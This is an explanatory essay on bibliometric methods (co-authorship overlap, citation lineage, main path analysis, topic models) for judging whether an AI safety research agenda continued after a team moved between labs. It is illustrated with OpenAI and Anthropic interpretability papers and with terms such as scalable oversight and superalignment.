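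Two of Roytburg and Miller's other choices are sensible for mapping a field but would distort a study of a team's departure. They left out preprints, partly to avoid counting papers twice, but preprints may be most of a company team's record. They also removed authors with only one paper, which would often exclude newcomers. If five of Lab A's seven newcomers have written only one paper, removing them raises the lab's overlap from 0.20 to 3/10 = 0.30, making the line of research appear to have stayed with the old team more than it did.

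### A corpus chosen by hand

For their study, the Columbia students, including Anna Thieser, instead chose 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand. They started with landmark papers, found more through social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers, then checked the selection against four reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students posted the results on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, and asked readers to check the list.

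More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10% had different or multiple affiliations across their papers, but they held most of the central positions. The students say most of them had changed jobs in mid-career. That would explain their position, because someone who changes employers gains a second set of co-authors and connects the two groups. But in a network that covers eleven years, a link between groups may reflect an old job change rather than a continuing collaboration.

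The students also built a network of institutions. They weighted each link by ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from the two institutions on a paper. A paper with five authors from each gives a weight of ln 26 ≈ 3.3, while a split of nine to one gives ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers in the corpus but ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions whose partners also have high scores. The students concluded that the companies are relatively insular. If that is right, a team's move from one company to another should be fairly easy to see in co-authorship data, because few outside collaborators would blur the boundaries between groups.

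Commenters doubted that the corpus could support conclusions like this. One thought 200 papers was too few and guessed that adding the lists of papers kept by fellowship programs such as MATS would bring the total to about 400 or 500. The same commenter thought these programs might also help explain why universities seemed so central. The students agreed that fellows' affiliations could make work done close to industry look academic, and said they would check how often this happened. They also planned to compare their results with a larger, less selective corpus, but worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the picture of such a fragmented field.

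Another commenter, josh l, objected that the reading lists amounted to a hidden selection rule, since they reflect what a few people and institutions treat as canon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, so a network built from citations would cover a very different population. Thieser replied that every purposive sample reflects someone's opinions and asked which people or institutions would balance this one. The students had considered citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for each paper's age. They also thought citations were more ambiguous than co-authorship, which people acknowledge publicly.

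The reply is fair for a study of who collaborates with whom, but the objection is more serious for a study of a departure. Papers take time to be recognized as landmarks, so a canonical list will probably include the old team's famous work and miss recent papers by its lesser-known successors. Lab A's line of research could then seem to end at the departure because its newer papers aren't on any reading list yet.

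### Where co-authorship misleads

Long author lists remain a problem even with good weights, because the overlap counts people rather than links. Suppose the analyst includes a report on a new model from Lab A with 101 authors, including the 3 stayers and 98 people who wrote none of the lab's other papers in this line of research. Lab A now has 108 later authors, and this one report has lowered its overlap with the old team from 0.20 to 3/113, or about 0.03.

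Leaving out papers with very many authors is a common remedy, but *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018) notes that there is no agreed cutoff. That study excluded the 1% of papers with the most authors, which for the computer-science database DBLP meant every paper with nine or more authors. A nine-author cutoff would be far too strict for alignment research. The 200 papers in the Columbia corpus have 1,815 different authors, so they average at least nine authors each. It is better to exclude papers by type, such as general reports on a model, and to show the result with and without them.

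Courtesy authorship, the practice of listing someone who contributed little to a paper as an author, has the opposite effect. Studies have repeatedly demonstrated the practice, according to *Measuring co-authorship and networking-adjusted scientific impact* (2008). Suppose one of Lab A's stayers becomes a manager and appears as the last author on all 4 later papers, while newcomers do all the research. The manager's name gives every paper an earlier author, which changes the verdict from "continued by others" to "continued by the same people".

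Author order might help to spot these cases. Kim and Diesner (2015) argue in *Coauthorship networks* that using equal links between co-authors in effect means assuming equal contributions, and they propose directed links that take the order of names into account. Newman decided against using order because some lists are alphabetical, which would penalize people whose names come late in the alphabet. For a small line of research, reading the contribution statements that some papers include is easier, as is checking whether the verdict holds without any author who appears only in a senior position.

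Former colleagues can also keep publishing together after they work for different employers. Suppose one stayer writes a paper with all five movers. Because the paper has a Lab A byline, a careless count adds the movers to Lab A's later authors. The lab then has 15 authors, including all eight members of the old team, and its overlap rises from 0.20 to 8/15, or about 0.53. To avoid this, the analyst should credit each person only to the employer listed beside that person's name. The joint paper is then evidence that one Lab A employee is working on the problem.

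Co-authorship can't show whether an agenda has continued when newcomers take over. If the three remaining team members move to other projects and seven new people write all of Lab A's later papers on the agenda, the overlap with the old team is zero. It would also be zero if Lab A had abandoned the agenda and those seven people worked on something unrelated. The analyst therefore has to check the papers' content and citations for a connection to the old team's work.

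## Following a line through citations

Newcomers who take over a research line usually cite its founders, even if they have never coauthored a paper with them. An analyst can therefore look for a citation lineage, a chain of papers in which each cites an earlier one in the same line. Such a chain can connect old and new papers even after the whole team has changed.

### Three kinds of link

The simplest link is a direct citation, where a newer paper lists an older one in its references. *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* traces the study of networks built from these links to a 1964 paper by Garfield and colleagues.

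Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work. According to *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018), Fano introduced the idea in 1956 and Kessler popularized it in 1963. Co-citation, which Small introduced in 1973, links two papers when a later paper cites both. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) describes Persson's 1994 proposal that works often cited together form a field's intellectual base and recent papers that share references form its research fronts.

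Direct citation and coupling both work as soon as a paper is published, because its reference list is already complete. An analyst can check which older papers it cites and which references it shares with others. Co-citation works only after other people have cited the paper, and the counts change as more citations arrive. If a team left a year ago, most of the papers that matter will be too new for co-citation. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) also prefers coupling for recent work because the links come from the authors' own choice of references, not from how later scientists interpreted the paper.

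The same study measures coupling by dividing the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. If one paper has 40 references, another has 50 and they share 18, the score is:

18 / √(40 × 50) = 18 / 44.7 ≈ 0.40

A score of 0 means the papers share no references, and 1 means their lists are identical. The division keeps long lists from inflating the score. A survey article with 400 references that shared the same 18 with the first paper would score only 18 / √(40 × 400) ≈ 0.14.

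Whether 0.40 is high depends on the field. *Generating Local Maps of Science using Deep Bibliographic Coupling* (2021) notes that two papers chosen at random almost never share a reference, but that sharing 2 or 3 out of 20 is common and does not mean much. An analyst can get a baseline by scoring the same paper against work on a neighboring topic from the same year. If Lab A's new paper scores 0.40 against Lab B's papers on the line and 0.08 against other interpretability papers, the two labs are probably working on the same thing. If the second score is 0.35, the labs may just belong to a field where everyone cites the same classics.

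Coupling is less useful for comparing papers from different years. Authors mostly cite newer work as time passes, so two papers on one research line can share very few references if they were published five years apart. Direct citation is better for connecting a line's old papers to its new ones, while coupling works better for comparing what the origin and the destination are doing at the same time.

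In large-scale tests, the best method depends on the task. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, sorted papers into topics and checked how well each method grouped the references of articles with at least 100 references. Direct citation did best. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) started from a few known biomedical papers and tried to find the rest of the literature covered by systematic reviews. Co-citation was the best single method there, but combining all three methods worked better still. This second task is closer to tracking an agenda after its team leaves, but the test used older literature that had had time to collect citations. For a line with tens of papers, an analyst can feasibly read every reference list, and direct citation is the natural place to start.

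### Main path analysis

A line of research with a hundred papers can contain thousands of citation chains. Main path analysis, which Hummon and Doreian proposed in 1989, reduces them to one. According to *Order in Innovation* (2023), the method was first used to trace the research that led to the discovery of DNA's structure.

Suppose a line of research has eight papers, P1 to P8. P2 and P3 both cite P1, and P4 cites both of them. The team then splits. Lab A publishes P5, which cites P4. Lab B publishes P6, which also cites P4, and then P7 and P8, which both cite P6.

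The analyst first finds the papers where chains start and end. Here every chain starts at P1 and ends at P5, P7 or P8. Two routes lead from P1 to P4 and three continue from P4, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 complete paths.

Next, the analyst counts how many of the six paths use each link. The count equals the number of ways to get from P1 to the link's start, multiplied by the number of ways to get from the link's end to a final paper.

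| Link | Ways to reach its start | Ways to continue from its end | Paths that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1→P2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| P1→P3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| P2→P4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| P3→P4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| P4→P5 (Lab A) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P4→P6 (Lab B) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| P6→P7 (Lab B) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P6→P8 (Lab B) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Finally, the analyst adds up the counts along each path and picks the path with the highest total. The path P1→P2→P4→P6→P7 scores 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 12, while P1→P2→P4→P5 scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The main path therefore runs through Lab B. Three other paths also score 12, since P3 can replace P2 and P8 can replace P7.

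Lab A published a paper that builds directly on the old work, which is evidence that the line continued there and did not simply move to Lab B. The main path leaves that paper out because Lab B published more. If Lab A posted three short follow-ups that each cited P5, the link P4→P5 would lie on 2 × 3 = 6 paths. The best path through Lab A would then score 18 against 16 for Lab B, and the main path would switch to Lab A, even if the follow-ups contained almost nothing new.

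Splitting one result over several papers has a similar effect. Without P8, the links P4→P5 and P4→P6 would each lie on two paths. Lab B would still lead 8 to 6, but only because P7 makes its chain one link longer.

The counting may also be unnecessary. In *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, Price and Evans (2025) tested several versions of the method, including the one used here, on artificial networks and more than twenty real ones. They found no advantage over taking the path with the most links. They also found any single path too restrictive, because many other papers are about equally important, and recommend looking at every paper on a longest path. In the example, this would bring back P3 and P8 but not P5, because the longest path through P5 has three links, while those through P3 and P8 have four.

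Main path analysis is a way to choose which papers to read first in a large line of research. To decide whether each lab continued that line, the analyst should trace each of its latest papers back to the old team's work.

The method also requires a network without loops, which is a small problem in this field. Authors revise preprints and web articles after they first appear, so two papers can cite each other. The analyst has to remove one of the two citations, usually the one added later.

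### Circuits, from OpenAI to Anthropic and back

Circuit-based interpretability is a useful real case because several of its early authors left OpenAI and others stayed. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) proposed studying neural networks one neuron and one connection at a time. It used "feature" for something a network detects, such as a curve or a dog's head, and "circuit" for a group of features and the connections between them. All six authors listed OpenAI as their employer. The article opened the Circuits thread, a series of nine short articles in the online journal Distill. The thread names nine contributors.

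After Chris Olah and others left to found Anthropic, the new company began publishing its Transformer Circuits articles in 2021, which applied the approach to language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a very small model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for one of Anthropic's commercial models. Olah and Shan Carter, who wrote *Zoom In* with four others, also co-wrote both papers.

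OpenAI published related work in the following years. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million possible features on GPT-4. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took a different approach and trained small language models in which most connections are set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. A hand count of the two reference lists gives:

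| References | OpenAI's 2024 paper | OpenAI's 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 72 | 71 |
| Articles from the 2020 Circuits thread | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's interpretability work | 7 | 8 |
| OpenAI's own later interpretability work | 2 | 1 |
| Posts on alignment forums | 6 | 3 |

The two papers build on the destination organization's work and on a little of OpenAI's recent work. Neither cites the articles that OpenAI researchers wrote in 2020.

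But the ideas in those articles matter to both papers. *Zoom In* discussed neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attributed this to "superposition", where a network spreads one feature over many neurons. They suggested either "unfolding" a trained network into pure features or training networks that don't have the problem. Sparse autoencoders do the first, and OpenAI's 2025 paper is close to the second. That paper discusses superposition but cites a 2022 Anthropic article for it. Someone who followed only direct citations would therefore date the idea two years too late and credit it to the wrong company.

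The bylines partly fill this gap. Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper. That paper cites a 2023 OpenAI article on explaining neurons, by a group that included Goh and Nick Cammarata, another of the six *Zoom In* authors. The 2025 paper has no author from the Circuits thread. It is connected to the earlier OpenAI work only by one citation of the 2024 paper and by two of its own authors, Leo Gao and Dan Mossing. Both co-wrote the 2023 article, and Gao also led the 2024 paper.

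On this evidence, the best verdict for OpenAI in 2024 is "changed into something else". The problem was the same and one earlier author was still involved, but the method was new. The verdict is provisional because the two papers are only part of OpenAI's output. The departure probably had little to do with the change of method, since Anthropic's researchers, including Olah and Carter, had also adopted sparse autoencoders.

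The other citation methods add less. The two OpenAI papers share 11 references, which gives a coupling score of 11 / √(72 × 71) ≈ 0.15. That is low, given that the papers have the same lead author and one cites the other. Four of the 11 are general machine-learning papers, such as the one that introduced the Adam training algorithm. An analyst who relied on coupling could easily have missed the connection.

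Co-citation analysis has only just become possible for the 2025 paper. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites it alongside a 2025 Transformer Circuits article, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites it alongside Anthropic work from 2022. Other researchers seem to treat the two companies' work as parts of one topic, but two papers are too few to conclude much.

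The highest-scoring main path through the four later papers crosses from Anthropic to OpenAI. It starts with Anthropic's 2023 article by Bricken and colleagues, continues to its 2024 article by Templeton and colleagues, and then passes through OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 papers. Templeton and colleagues open by recalling the 2023 result. OpenAI's 2024 paper cites both Anthropic articles, and its 2025 paper cites all three earlier papers. This pattern is probably more realistic than the invented example, in which the line forks and the two labs never cite each other again.

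### What a citation database would miss

These counts came from reading the papers' own reference lists. A database could produce very different counts, because much of the relevant work exists only on websites.

Of the 72 entries in the 2024 paper's reference list, 14 are web-only interpretability work: six by Anthropic, six forum posts, and two by OpenAI (the article on explaining neurons and a software tool). If a database dropped all 14, the only Anthropic reference left would be a 2022 article that is also on arXiv, and no references to OpenAI's interpretability work would remain. The paper would then seem to have almost no connection to either company's earlier research.

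The same gap would change the comparison between the companies for the 2025 paper. Seven of its eight Anthropic references are web-only, while its one reference to OpenAI's interpretability work is on arXiv, so the database would show a ratio of one to one instead of eight to one.

Some databases create entries for web pages that people cite often, so the loss is not always this bad. The analyst should check that each key item has an entry before relying on the database's counts. *Zoom In* is easier to find than most of the Anthropic articles because Distill gave it a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals assign to papers. For this line, a database is more likely to have the origin's old work than the destination's new work, so the line could appear to have stopped when it had only moved.

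Informal publications can matter as much as full papers. Four of the seven Anthropic references in Gao and colleagues' 2024 paper are to sections of the company's monthly updates. Three of those sections are in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, where Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Gao and colleagues still took an approach to scaling from one section and part of the training procedure for their comparison models from another.

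Conference papers can be missing too. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) chose ten leading AI conferences, but three, including NeurIPS, were not in their version of Scopus, so they had to use others instead. They also note that OpenAI publishes mostly through its own channels.

Reference lists can also contain errors. The 2025 paper lists one preprint twice, under two different years. It also says that Olah and colleagues first found circuits in image models in 2017, and cites an article on visualizing features. *Zoom In*, which introduced the circuits agenda, came out in 2020. Gao and colleagues may have meant to cite *Zoom In*, but a program that follows references will link their paper to the 2017 article.

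### Why one paper cites another

A citation shows that the authors knew about a paper, or at least its title, but not that they used it. Some citations are ceremonial, meaning that authors include them to acknowledge a famous work or because it is customary in papers on the topic. The 2017 reference seems to be one of these, since it supports a single sentence about history.

Researchers who study citation function sort citations by their purpose in the text, typically background, use of a method, or comparison of results. They can do this by hand or train a classifier to predict the category from the sentences around each citation. Semantic Scholar, for example, labels some citations this way.

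Sorting the citations in OpenAI's 2024 paper this way by hand makes its link to Anthropic look stronger. Gao and colleagues took their baseline autoencoder from Bricken and colleagues and used a procedure from Templeton and colleagues to search for features. They modeled one part of the training on a technique from Anthropic's January update and based one of their quality measures on an idea from the April update. They used methods or ideas from at least six of the seven Anthropic works they cite, which is much better evidence of a lineage than seven mentions in a list of related work would be.

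The 2025 paper has one more Anthropic reference than the earlier paper but depends less on Anthropic's methods. Gao and colleagues take the idea of superposition from one reference, but they discuss others mainly to point out limitations, for example that their circuits leave part of the model's attention unexplained. They present their own approach as a new paradigm.

A paper can also cite one work for several purposes. The 2024 paper cites Bricken and colleagues as background, as the source of its baseline, and for a pattern that Gao and colleagues looked for and did not find. A classifier that labels each mention separately would put the work in three categories. To trace a research line, it makes sense to record the strongest use, which here is the borrowed method.

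Citation classifiers can't detect influence that a paper doesn't cite. In the 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues connect their sparse models to ordinary ones with components that can be viewed as sparse autoencoders, as they explain in a footnote without a reference. Their review of earlier work cites the 2024 paper, but only as one of six studies of sparse autoencoders, which understates how much of the method carried over.

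In a study of continuity, a researcher's citations of their own earlier work on the same problem are useful evidence. Analysts often remove self-citations when they measure a paper's influence, because authors can raise their own counts, but removing them from the 2025 paper would eliminate its only reference to OpenAI's interpretability research. It is better to report the results with and without self-citations, particularly at the destination, where the recruits may be the only people who cite their old papers.

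A lab that continues a line internally may have little to cite, because its researchers can build on code, memos and failed experiments that outsiders never see. Acknowledgments sometimes mention this internal work. In the 2024 paper, Gao and coauthors thank colleagues for an early visualization program, improvements to the code that loaded the model's activity, and first ideas about grouping features. They also thank Olah for discussions, as they do in 2025. None of this would appear in a citation network, but the thanks to Olah show that one of the movers was still in contact with the people working on the problem at OpenAI.

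Some citations that look like a lineage may only reflect how industry researchers cite in general. Gnewuch and colleagues analyzed about 49,800 papers and found that industry-funded research increasingly cites other industry-funded research, although the difference from other papers was small, at about 2%. It also cites newer work than other research does. Both tendencies would lead OpenAI's researchers to cite Anthropic's recent articles more and their own company's older ones less, whether or not anyone had left. The study covered conference papers and its data ended in 2022, so the effect could be larger or smaller for AI companies' preprints today.

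A comparison group would help separate the two explanations. An analyst could take 2024 papers on sparse autoencoders from other groups, such as Google DeepMind, and count how many cite Anthropic's work and how many cite the 2020 thread. If they cite Anthropic about as often as OpenAI does, OpenAI's references mostly show that Anthropic had become the standard source on the method. If they cite the 2020 thread and OpenAI does not, the missing references are peculiar to OpenAI's papers and need another explanation. Comparing how often people cite a scientist's work before and after a move would not answer this question, because citation rates measure attention rather than what later researchers built on.

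## Topic models, and agendas that change their name

OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders cites none of the 2020 Circuits articles, but it uses the word "feature" in much the same way. Comparing texts can reveal connections like this that reference lists miss. The usual tool is a topic model, a statistical model that sorts documents into themes by their words. An analyst can run one on a lab's abstracts from before and after a departure to see whether the mix of themes changed.

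Topic models track wording, but a lab can rename a research line without changing the work, or keep a familiar name for something new. The models are therefore better for finding papers to read than for deciding whether a line continued.

### Three ways to sort papers

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. An abstract might be 70% about human feedback and 30% about robotics. One way to fit the model is Gibbs sampling:

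1. The analyst chooses the number of topics, K.
2. The program assigns every word in every document to a random topic.
3. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each. A topic is more likely if it is common elsewhere in that document and if the word is common in that topic.
4. It repeats the third step, often thousands of times, until the overall pattern changes little.

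Suppose the program reaches the word "reward" in an abstract where 6 of the other words belong to topic 1 and 2 belong to topic 2. "Reward" makes up 1% of all the words in topic 1 and 4% of those in topic 2. The weights are 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, so the word goes to topic 2 with a probability of 0.08/0.14, or about 57%. (Real programs add small constants so that no topic is ever impossible.)

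Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) starts with a table that has a row for each document and a column for each word. The entries are usually TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are common in one document but rare in the others. The program then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

X ≈ W × H

W links papers to topics, and H links topics to words. For 20 papers, 4,000 words and 3 topics, the two matrices hold 20 × 3 + 3 × 4,000 = 12,060 numbers instead of 80,000. No entry can be negative, so a topic can only add words to a paper, which makes the topics easier to interpret.

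The third approach uses embeddings. A language model turns each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar abstracts getting similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm then groups the similar ones. Xia, Zhu and colleagues did this for conference papers on large language models in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025). They used Ward's method, which starts with each paper in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that, when combined, least increase the spread within groups. They stopped at 50 groups and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a label for each.

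BERTopic, a popular program of this type, first compresses the embeddings to a few dimensions. It can leave papers unsorted if they fit no group.

Embeddings have an advantage when a line of research changes its vocabulary, because a language model is likely to place "overseeing" and "supervising" an AI system close together. LDA and NMF connect the two words only if they tend to appear with the same other words. A label written by a language model, however, can make a group look more coherent than it is. For example, "human feedback" is a reasonable label for a group of 20 papers if 12 are about human feedback, even though the other 8 are about something else.

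### What the analyst has to choose

Suppose an analyst runs a model with three topics on the papers from Lab A and Lab B. Topic 1 is human feedback, topic 2 is interpretability and topic 3 is the testing of AI agents. The average shares are:

| Papers | Human feedback | Interpretability | Agent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old team, before the departure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lab A, after | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
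| Lab B, after | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The cosine similarity of two sets of topic shares is the sum of their topic-by-topic products divided by the product of their lengths, where a set's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. For Lab A, the sum of products is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.26. The lengths are √0.46 ≈ 0.678 for the old team and √0.38 ≈ 0.616 for Lab A, so their similarity is 0.26 / (0.678 × 0.616) ≈ 0.62. For Lab B, the similarity is 0.43 / (0.678 × 0.648) ≈ 0.98.

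With three topics, the line appears to have moved to Lab B and mostly stopped at Lab A. If the analyst had asked for two topics, and the program had combined human feedback and agent testing into a single topic on training and testing, the old team's shares and Lab A's would both be (0.7, 0.3), a similarity of exactly 1. Lab B's would be (0.6, 0.4), a similarity to the old team of about 0.98, so Lab A would appear to be the closer successor.

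Too many topics cause the opposite problem. If the program splits human feedback into one topic on comparing answers and another on written critiques, a team that moves from comparisons to critiques seems to have dropped its subject.

Similarity scores also need a baseline. A lab that divided its work equally among the three topics would score 0.85 against the old team without sharing its focus, so 0.62 is below the baseline and 0.98 is only 0.13 above it. With four papers, a single one can also change the result. If one of Lab A's papers is entirely about agent testing and the analyst decides it is not part of the line, the lab's similarity rises from 0.62 to 0.79.

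The analyst also chooses whether to use abstracts or full texts, which common words to remove, and what to do with unsorted papers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) ran BERTopic on 1,089 abstracts, and 285 of them (26%) ended up in a residual group. At that rate, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of Lab A's four papers would have no topic. The paper also set the program to consider only two neighbors of each abstract when compressing the embeddings, instead of the default 15. A low number emphasizes local similarities, so a slightly different set of papers could well have produced different groups.

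Two runs on the same papers can give different topics. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) tested a standard LDA program and four newer models based on neural networks. They used two collections of texts (Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills), two vocabulary sizes and four numbers of topics. For each of the 16 combinations, they ran every model ten times with randomly chosen settings. They matched the topics from each pair of runs and measured the distance between the matched topics' word rankings, where 0 means the same ranking and 1 means no overlap.

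The average distance was between 0.22 and 0.41 for LDA, depending on the combination, and between 0.38 and 0.84 for the newer models. LDA was the most stable in all 16 combinations. Its topics also tended to be a better match for categories assigned by people. The newer models improved when Hoyle and colleagues fixed the settings at good values, but LDA still did better in most cases.

The rankings of documents within each topic were much less stable, with average distances of 0.62 to 0.80 even for LDA. This result is more worrying for a study of a team's departure, because the study depends on knowing which papers belong to a topic. However, the measure gives most weight to the top of each ranking, so part of the distance may come from changes in order among documents that all fit the topic well.

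Hoyle and colleagues did not test BERTopic, and there seems to be no equally thorough test of it on research papers. They did find a fairly easy remedy, which was to group similar topics from the ten runs and average them. The combined version matched human categories better than the median run in 97% of their comparisons, and it always did better than the worst run. For a small line of research, it is also worth reporting how much the similarity score varies between runs and between 5, 10 and 20 topics, for example. If Lab A's score ranges from 0.6 to 1.0, the result is inconclusive.

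### When the whole field changes its words

A lab's topics can shift because the whole field's topics shifted. Xia and colleagues found 503 papers related to large language models at 77 computer-science conferences in 2019, and 7,109 in 2024. A team that studied game-playing agents in 2019 and language models in 2024 may have kept its research problem and changed only the technology it studied.

Suppose the topic shares for the whole field moved from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) over the period in the example. The cosine similarity between the field's earlier and later shares would be 0.29/0.38 ≈ 0.76, and Lab A's later shares would be identical to the field's. Much of the fall to 0.62 could then have happened even if the team had stayed.

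Shared vocabulary can also make different work look alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared embeddings of AI safety and AI ethics papers and found that the two sets of papers have become more similar over time. They suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. If writing tools are the cause, two labs' abstracts could be more alike in 2026 than in 2020 even if their research had nothing more in common.

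### What text analysis has found about alignment research

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) was the first large study of this kind. It collected work from many sources but limited its main analysis to arXiv preprints and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post informal work. Another version of the paper, *Understanding AI alignment research*, explains that those two sources held a large part of the published research and had a consistent structure. The study turned each title and abstract into an embedding and grouped the embeddings into clusters. It concluded that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel.

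The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, but one of its errors is still instructive. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to see arXiv publications decline in the most recent years. According to their summary on the Alignment Forum, the decline was spurious, and they corrected it in the published dataset. An analyst looking for the effect of a departure in those years would have seen an apparent one in the uncorrected data.

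Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a more recent and more carefully balanced corpus of 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, up to July 2025. The ethics papers came from two conferences. The safety papers came from an earlier dataset of peer-reviewed work, supplemented with papers from 35 labs and from individual researchers. They ran BERTopic but found its topics too coarse for detailed analysis, so they used it only to help design their own, much finer categories, with 56 types of risk and 70 types of remedy for safety alone. One of them then went through the papers in random order and assigned each up to three categories based on its title and abstract. They acknowledge that no second person checked these labels.

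Dönmez and Falenska studied a narrower subject, how papers in computational linguistics define socially desirable behavior in AI systems. They started with about 34,000 English abstracts from 2022 to August 2025 and kept those that contained at least two of seven keywords, such as "align", "feedback" and "prefer". They used BERTopic to sort these 1,089 papers into 20 groups, then removed ten that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or machine translation. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers. The final corpus had 281 papers, which they sorted into ten clusters using NMF.

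The clusters matched the annotators' manual labels for most papers. Where they differed, the papers often used a word such as "values" in an unusual sense or left out a key term. Both are common when researchers rename their work.

The two automatic filters could also remove papers from a renamed line of research. "Oversight" and "supervision" are not among the seven keywords, so a paper on overseeing AI systems could be filtered out before the topic model ran. One of the ten removed groups covered reasoning and self-improvement in language models, which could easily include alignment papers.

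Analysts can avoid the vocabulary problem by clustering papers by their citations instead. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used this method in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. A renamed line of research could stay in one cluster if its authors still cite the same work.

### Names and work can change separately

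There are four possible combinations of name and work after a departure:

| | Problem and methods stay the same | Problem or methods change |
|---|---|---|
| **Name stays the same** | Ordinary continuation | The name has outlived the original work |
| **Name changes** | Relabeling | A changed agenda with a name to match |

A keyword search gives the right result in the top-left and bottom-right cells. In the other two, it either misses a line of research that continued or suggests that one continued when it did not.

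Deep learning is probably the best-known case of renaming in AI. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) recount in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that neural networks date from the 1960s but returned to dominance between 2010 and 2020 under the name "deep learning". The number of papers on them rose thirtyfold in that decade. The change was partly a relabeling of an old idea, but researchers had also found better ways to train networks with many layers and had far more data and computing power.

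### Scalable oversight, superalignment and automated alignment research

Three agenda names from AI companies are harder to separate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, made the term "scalable oversight" well known. In the paper, the term refers to the problem of training an AI system with feedback on only a small fraction of its actions, because it is impractical for a person to judge them all.

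By 2022, Anthropic was using the same name for a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman and colleagues, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. More feedback would solve the 2016 problem but not this one, because the people giving the feedback might be wrong. In the paper's experiment, people without expert knowledge answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and did better than either the chatbot alone or unaided people.

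*Our Approach to Alignment Research*, also from 2022, describes a related OpenAI plan with three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. The second part is scalable oversight under a plainer name, and the third is what people now call automated alignment research.

"Superalignment" came a year later. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. It said this would require scalable oversight, work on how models generalize from limited supervision, automated interpretability, and deliberate tests on misaligned models.

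So the three names do not describe one problem:

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight, 2016 | A problem: human feedback is too expensive to give on everything |
| Scalable oversight, 2022 | A problem: people may be unable to judge the work correctly |
| Automated alignment research | A method: AI systems do some of the research |
| Superalignment | A program: several problems, with automated research as the main route |

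Scalable oversight and superalignment both deal with the problem that people will need to rely on AI work they can't fully check. An automated alignment researcher is an example, since someone has to decide whether its research is sound. But scalable oversight is only one part of superalignment, and a lab could make progress on it without automating any research.

When Jan Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, he announced that he would continue the "superalignment mission" there, with a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong model with a weaker one's supervision) and automated alignment research. An analyst who searched Anthropic's papers for "superalignment" could easily miss this team's work. One who treated every Anthropic paper on scalable oversight as a continuation of OpenAI's program would count too much, because Anthropic had been publishing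 on the subject since at least 2022. Leike's announcement is good evidence of his intentions, but an analyst can learn what the team did only from its later papers.

The name "superalignment" is just as unreliable for dating the work at OpenAI. In 2022, a year before the announcement, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries to help people spot more flaws. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to do the same for code. Both papers address the same problem with similar methods, and Leike co-wrote both. A search for "superalignment" would probably date the start of this work to 2023, although it had begun by 2022. The second paper appeared about six weeks after Leike left, so it most likely reports work done before then.

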